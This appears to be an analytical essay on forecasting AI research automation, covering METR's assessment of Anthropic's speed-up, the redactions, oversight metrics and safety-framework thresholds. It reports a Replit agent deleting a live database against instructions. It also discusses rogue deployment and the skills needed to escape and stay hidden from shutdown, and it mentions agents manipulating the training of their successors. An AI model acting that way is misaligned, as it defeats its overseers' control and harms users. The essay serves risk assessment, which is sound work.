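Cotra's January 2026 forecast has held up better than her March revision. In January, her median forecast for METR's 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. In March, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. The measured horizon was 27 hours in November, and the current trend would take it to about 35 by the end of December. The new tasks are harder than the ones she had in mind, which may explain some of the shortfall from her March guess. But she was also reacting to a jump that, as she acknowledged, METR could hardly measure.

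Cotra's argument about long projects doesn't depend on that number. People nearly always divide a year-long project among several workers, which they can't usefully do with a one-hour debugging job. Cotra sees many year-long projects as collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If that is right, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make continued progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing and others carrying out the pieces.

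Cotra doubts that splitting up a large project will fully work, because everyone on it benefits from understanding the whole. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself be a two-month task. Even so, 80 hours is much less than the one to three years that Kokotajlo's estimates required. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has suggested measuring a task by how long a large team would need, so that easily divided work would not count as long.

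In *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, Cotra instead defines milestones by whether people are still needed. AI reaches parity in a field when an organisation would do better to dismiss all its people in that field than to go back to the AI of 2020. Greenblatt reports that her median for parity in AI research is early 2030, a year before his own. Her definition covers every difficulty, including ones nobody has thought of. But no company will dismiss all its researchers to test this, so people will have to judge from indirect evidence whether AI has reached parity.

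### How much do the dates depend on the chosen difficulty?

Each forecaster expects a different difficulty to hold agents back for longest.

| Forecast | Main remaining difficulty | Median or most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | Long tasks | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| FutureSearch, April 2025 | Missing feedback | Superhuman coder in 2033 |
| Cotra, early 2026 | Dividing a project without losing sight of the whole | Parity in AI research in early 2030 |
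| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Taste and judgement | Parity in AI research in early 2031 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Research taste | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

Estimates of these difficulties affect the forecasts, but less than some other assumptions do. Replacing Lifland's estimates for complexity, missing feedback and interacting projects with FutureSearch's would add 21 months at the 2024 pace of progress, or fewer calendar months if AI speeds up research. Removing that speed-up delays Lifland's forecast date by four years. In an example from METR, changing a single growth parameter moves the forecast arrival of the automated coder by 21 years.

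Forecasters who agree on the difficulty can also disagree about how fast it is shrinking. Greenblatt in April and Lifland and colleagues in November both treated taste as crucial, yet the dates they forecast are more than three years apart. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. But in Epoch AI's trials on its own work, where people had to judge the results, newer models were still weak at picking out what mattered. The 2027 date is much more likely to be right if taste learned on verifiable tasks carries over to work that people have to judge.

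## What would finishing a large project tell us about risk?

An agent that finishes a large software project has shown that it can do much of the programming in AI research. Its success is weak evidence about whether it could escape human control, and almost no evidence about whether people can safely stop reading its code. Both risks depend heavily on things a project doesn't measure, such as which systems the agent's owners let it access.

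### Which parts of AI research resemble a software project?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. The table compares each stage with a well-specified software project.

| Stage | Example | What a finished project shows about it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing ideas | Pick which of fifty changes to a training method to test | Little, because somebody else chose the goal |
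| Designing experiments | Write the training code and collect the data | A lot about the code, less about whether the experiment answers the question |
| Running experiments | Notice that a huge training run is going wrong and rescue it | Something about recovering from errors, though a failed run costs far more than a failed test |
| Analysing results | Decide whether a small improvement is real | Little |

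Agents have made the most progress at coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code as they did before 2026. It adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

Kwa (2026), in a note that some colleagues at METR disagree with, calculated that eight times as much code would still more than double a researcher's output, provided the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. In a simple model where output is the square root of code multiplied by all other work, eight times as much code multiplies output by 2.8. If the new code doesn't meet that condition and the amount of useful code only triples, output is multiplied by 1.7.

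### Why doubling progress takes much more than double the labour

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and faster programming doesn't supply it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, illustrates what doubling the rate of progress means. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, a company's "effective" computing power grows ninefold. At double that rate of progress, it would grow 81-fold in a year, as much as it would ordinarily grow in two.

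If computing still only triples, better algorithms have to provide the other 27-fold. That is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter about equally for finding better algorithms. With no extra computing, tripling the pace of discovery then takes nine times as much labour. If AI multiplies labour by L, overall progress in this example speeds up by

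(1 + √L) / 2

| Labour multiplied by | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 1× |
| 4 | 2× | 1.5× |
| 9 | 3× | 2× |
| 25 | 5× | 3× |

Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labour gain has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that Anthropic would now need about a tenfold gain to progress twice as fast, and notes that its staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

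A tenfold gain would be hard to get from agents that only write programs. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that even a fourfold gain should be as useful as giving every technical employee four working hours for each actual hour, for meetings and thinking as well as programming. It called a gain that large very unlikely at the time. People also find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median gain in the value of respondents' work was only 1.4 to 2 times.

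### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence on AI R&D automation comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free tokens.

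METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, scores have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Many of the benchmarks are close to saturation, so they are becoming less useful for measuring the pace.

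METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Yet AI could not independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers had seen "signs of life". If METR is right, AI can double a company's rate of progress while people still lead the work that matters most. Anyone waiting for an agent to finish a huge project alone could easily miss such a speed-up.

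METR (2026) had warned about the same mistake in the spring, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It objected that the company's argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also argues that a doubling of progress mostly due to labour would rule out the strongest versions of some economists' view that a shortage of computing for experiments would cancel out most of the benefit of extra research labour. Davidson still considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps accelerating its own improvement, far from inevitable, because a shortage could slow progress later.

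### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it did this to avoid helping other developers speed up. The removed material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

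The analysis of bottlenecks is probably the most important loss. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That claim matters a great deal for what happens next, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

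METR's access had other limits. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

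METR publicly criticised the redactions even though it thought it might lose access to companies as a result, which is a good reason to trust its sincerity. But sincere researchers can misread ambiguous data, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The range from 1.3 to 3 therefore deserves more weight than the figure of 2.

Brinsa also describes a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it gave a central estimate just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty,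 but 2 is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

### How could companies measure automation directly?

Suppose two AI companies have agents that are equally good at building compilers. At one company, people choose the experiments and read all the important code. The other has dismissed half its researchers and lets agents approve each other's changes. A software benchmark wouldn't show that the second company has automated much more of its research.

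Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that could tell us about risk. Some track how much work AI has taken over, such as the number of human researchers, how they spend their time, and the share of the research budget that goes to capital rather than labour. Others track who is in charge by recording how often AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, what agents have permission to do, and how often they try to subvert their instructions.

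Several metrics aim to measure the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow this gap, because agents leave detailed logs and companies can monitor them constantly. It could also widen the gap, because agents produce more work than people can check, and researchers who no longer work with the code may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. No single metric is enough to tell whether the gap is narrowing or widening, but Chan and colleagues would be seriously concerned if agents made more of the high-stakes decisions while people found more defects in the agents' work.

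The easiest metrics to collect aren't always informative. Chan and colleagues list staff surveys among the simplest options for companies, but METR found in its review that Anthropic's survey on the use of its models provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Records of how a company uses its computing power would be harder to misread, and the check that Anthropic withdrew from METR's assessment would have supplied some.

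### Could the agent escape human control?

METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed this risk for agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the assessment as finding that those agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

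Starting one is probably much easier than keeping it going for months against people who want to shut it down. A large software project tests several of the skills needed to keep it going, but not several others.

| What a lasting rogue deployment needs | Does a large software project test it? |
|---|---|
| Planning over weeks | Yes |
| Keeping track of the work across sessions | Yes, although shared files and good notes help |
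| Recovering from mistakes | Partly, because an agent can undo most mistakes in a repository |
| Money, accounts and computers | No, the owner supplies them |
| Carrying on while people try to stop it | No, everybody involved wants the project to succeed |
| A motive | No |

Success on a large project is hard to apply to this risk because agents often finish such projects by making many mistakes and repairing them, while a rogue agent that somebody notices may not get a second chance. If it had a 1% chance of being discovered each day, it would have about a 40% chance of staying hidden for 90 days and less than a 3% chance of staying hidden for a year.

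RepliBench, a 2025 test suite from Britain's AI Security Institute, tests the missing skills more directly. It covers obtaining resources, copying a model's weights, starting the copy on new computers and keeping it running. The models of early 2025 could do many of the separate steps, such as renting cloud computers, but they struggled with identity checks and with deployments that had to last. The scores are too old to describe current agents, but the list of skills is still useful because an agent that is excellent at building compilers could fail at half of those skills.

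An agent could also do serious damage without leaving the company or working for long. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The main concern is agents inside AI companies, which might manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about their safety. A harmful change could be a few lines long. Whether it succeeds depends on the agent's access and on who checks its work, so the agent's record on large projects is a poor guide to the danger.

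### What happens when nobody reads the code?

Unreviewed changes to important systems caused expensive accidents long before agents wrote code. In August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the last one. The new software reused an old switch, which activated obsolete code on the eighth server. The firm lost more than $460 million on trades it made in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that no second technician had reviewed the installation.

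Agents have also caused smaller accidents. In July 2025 an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. Lemkin recovered the data.

Tests of the finished program would not have prevented either accident. An agent could write a perfect version of Knight's software, pass every hidden test, and still install it on only seven servers. These cases show what can go wrong but not how often, and the first involved only people.

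Risk depends on the amount of code as well as its quality. Suppose agents let a company write eight times as much code with half as many serious faults per line. The company would then have four times as many serious faults. If its engineers used to read all the code and can still read only the same amount, they would now read an eighth of it.

A celebrated success could make this worse by persuading owners that they no longer need to check. Programmers already trust compilers this way, and Chan and colleagues cite higher-level programming languages as a tool that let people build more complex software that still mostly did what they intended. But a compiler has a precise job that rarely changes, while the bicycle shop's agent has to decide what the owner meant. Human reviewers still reject a good deal of agent-written code that passes its tests.

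### What do the safety frameworks use as triggers?

None of the three leading companies' frameworks discussed here makes finishing a large software project a trigger. Anthropic came fairly close with its original policy, which used "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours" as a benchmark for autonomy, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). METR's measurements put leading models above that range by early 2026.

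In March 2025 Anthropic added a separate threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross this threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

The version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 gives two ways to cross the threshold for AI R&D:

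- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- Anthropic sees or expects twice the rate of progress it would have had without significant help from AI, the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

Finishing a large project is partial evidence that agents can do engineers' work, since it shows that they can do some of it. It has little bearing on a measure that tracks the result of automation and ignores how agents achieve it. The advantage of such a measure is that nobody has to list every ability that AI research requires.

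OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also used both ability and results to define its thresholds. Its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement was a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Its "Critical" threshold was either a model that could act as a superhuman research scientist or one that could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI set no threshold for long-range autonomy, which it listed only as an area for research. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 had one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates progress beyond historical rates, and another for AI that can automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a cost similar to the team's. Finishing a large project is most relevant to OpenAI's "High"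 threshold.

Thresholds based on results can still be triggered late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In November, in its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted assessment, judged that Anthropic had already crossed it.

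### How much should one success change anyone's mind?

A model can finish a large software project while posing little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Carlini's C compiler, yet METR agreed with Anthropic that this risk was very low for that model. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had.

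In the same few months, METR found that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment. At that time, Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Reliable success on year-long projects would therefore have come too late to serve as a warning of that risk.

Success is weaker evidence of risk when more harmless agents would also succeed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new agent can do most AI research unaided. Suppose also that an agent with that ability has a 90% chance of finishing a certain year-long project, and that an agent without it still has a 50% chance because the project comes with thousands of tests. If the new agent succeeds, the probability that it has the ability rises only from 20% to 31%.

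Now suppose the project has vague requirements and no tests, so that 80% of the agents with the ability would finish it but only 10% of the others would. If an agent finished the project, the probability that it has the ability would rise to 67%.

Failure on either project would lower it to about 5%. That would be reassuring evidence that an agent can't do most AI research alone, but METR thinks Anthropic's progress doubled before its models could do that.
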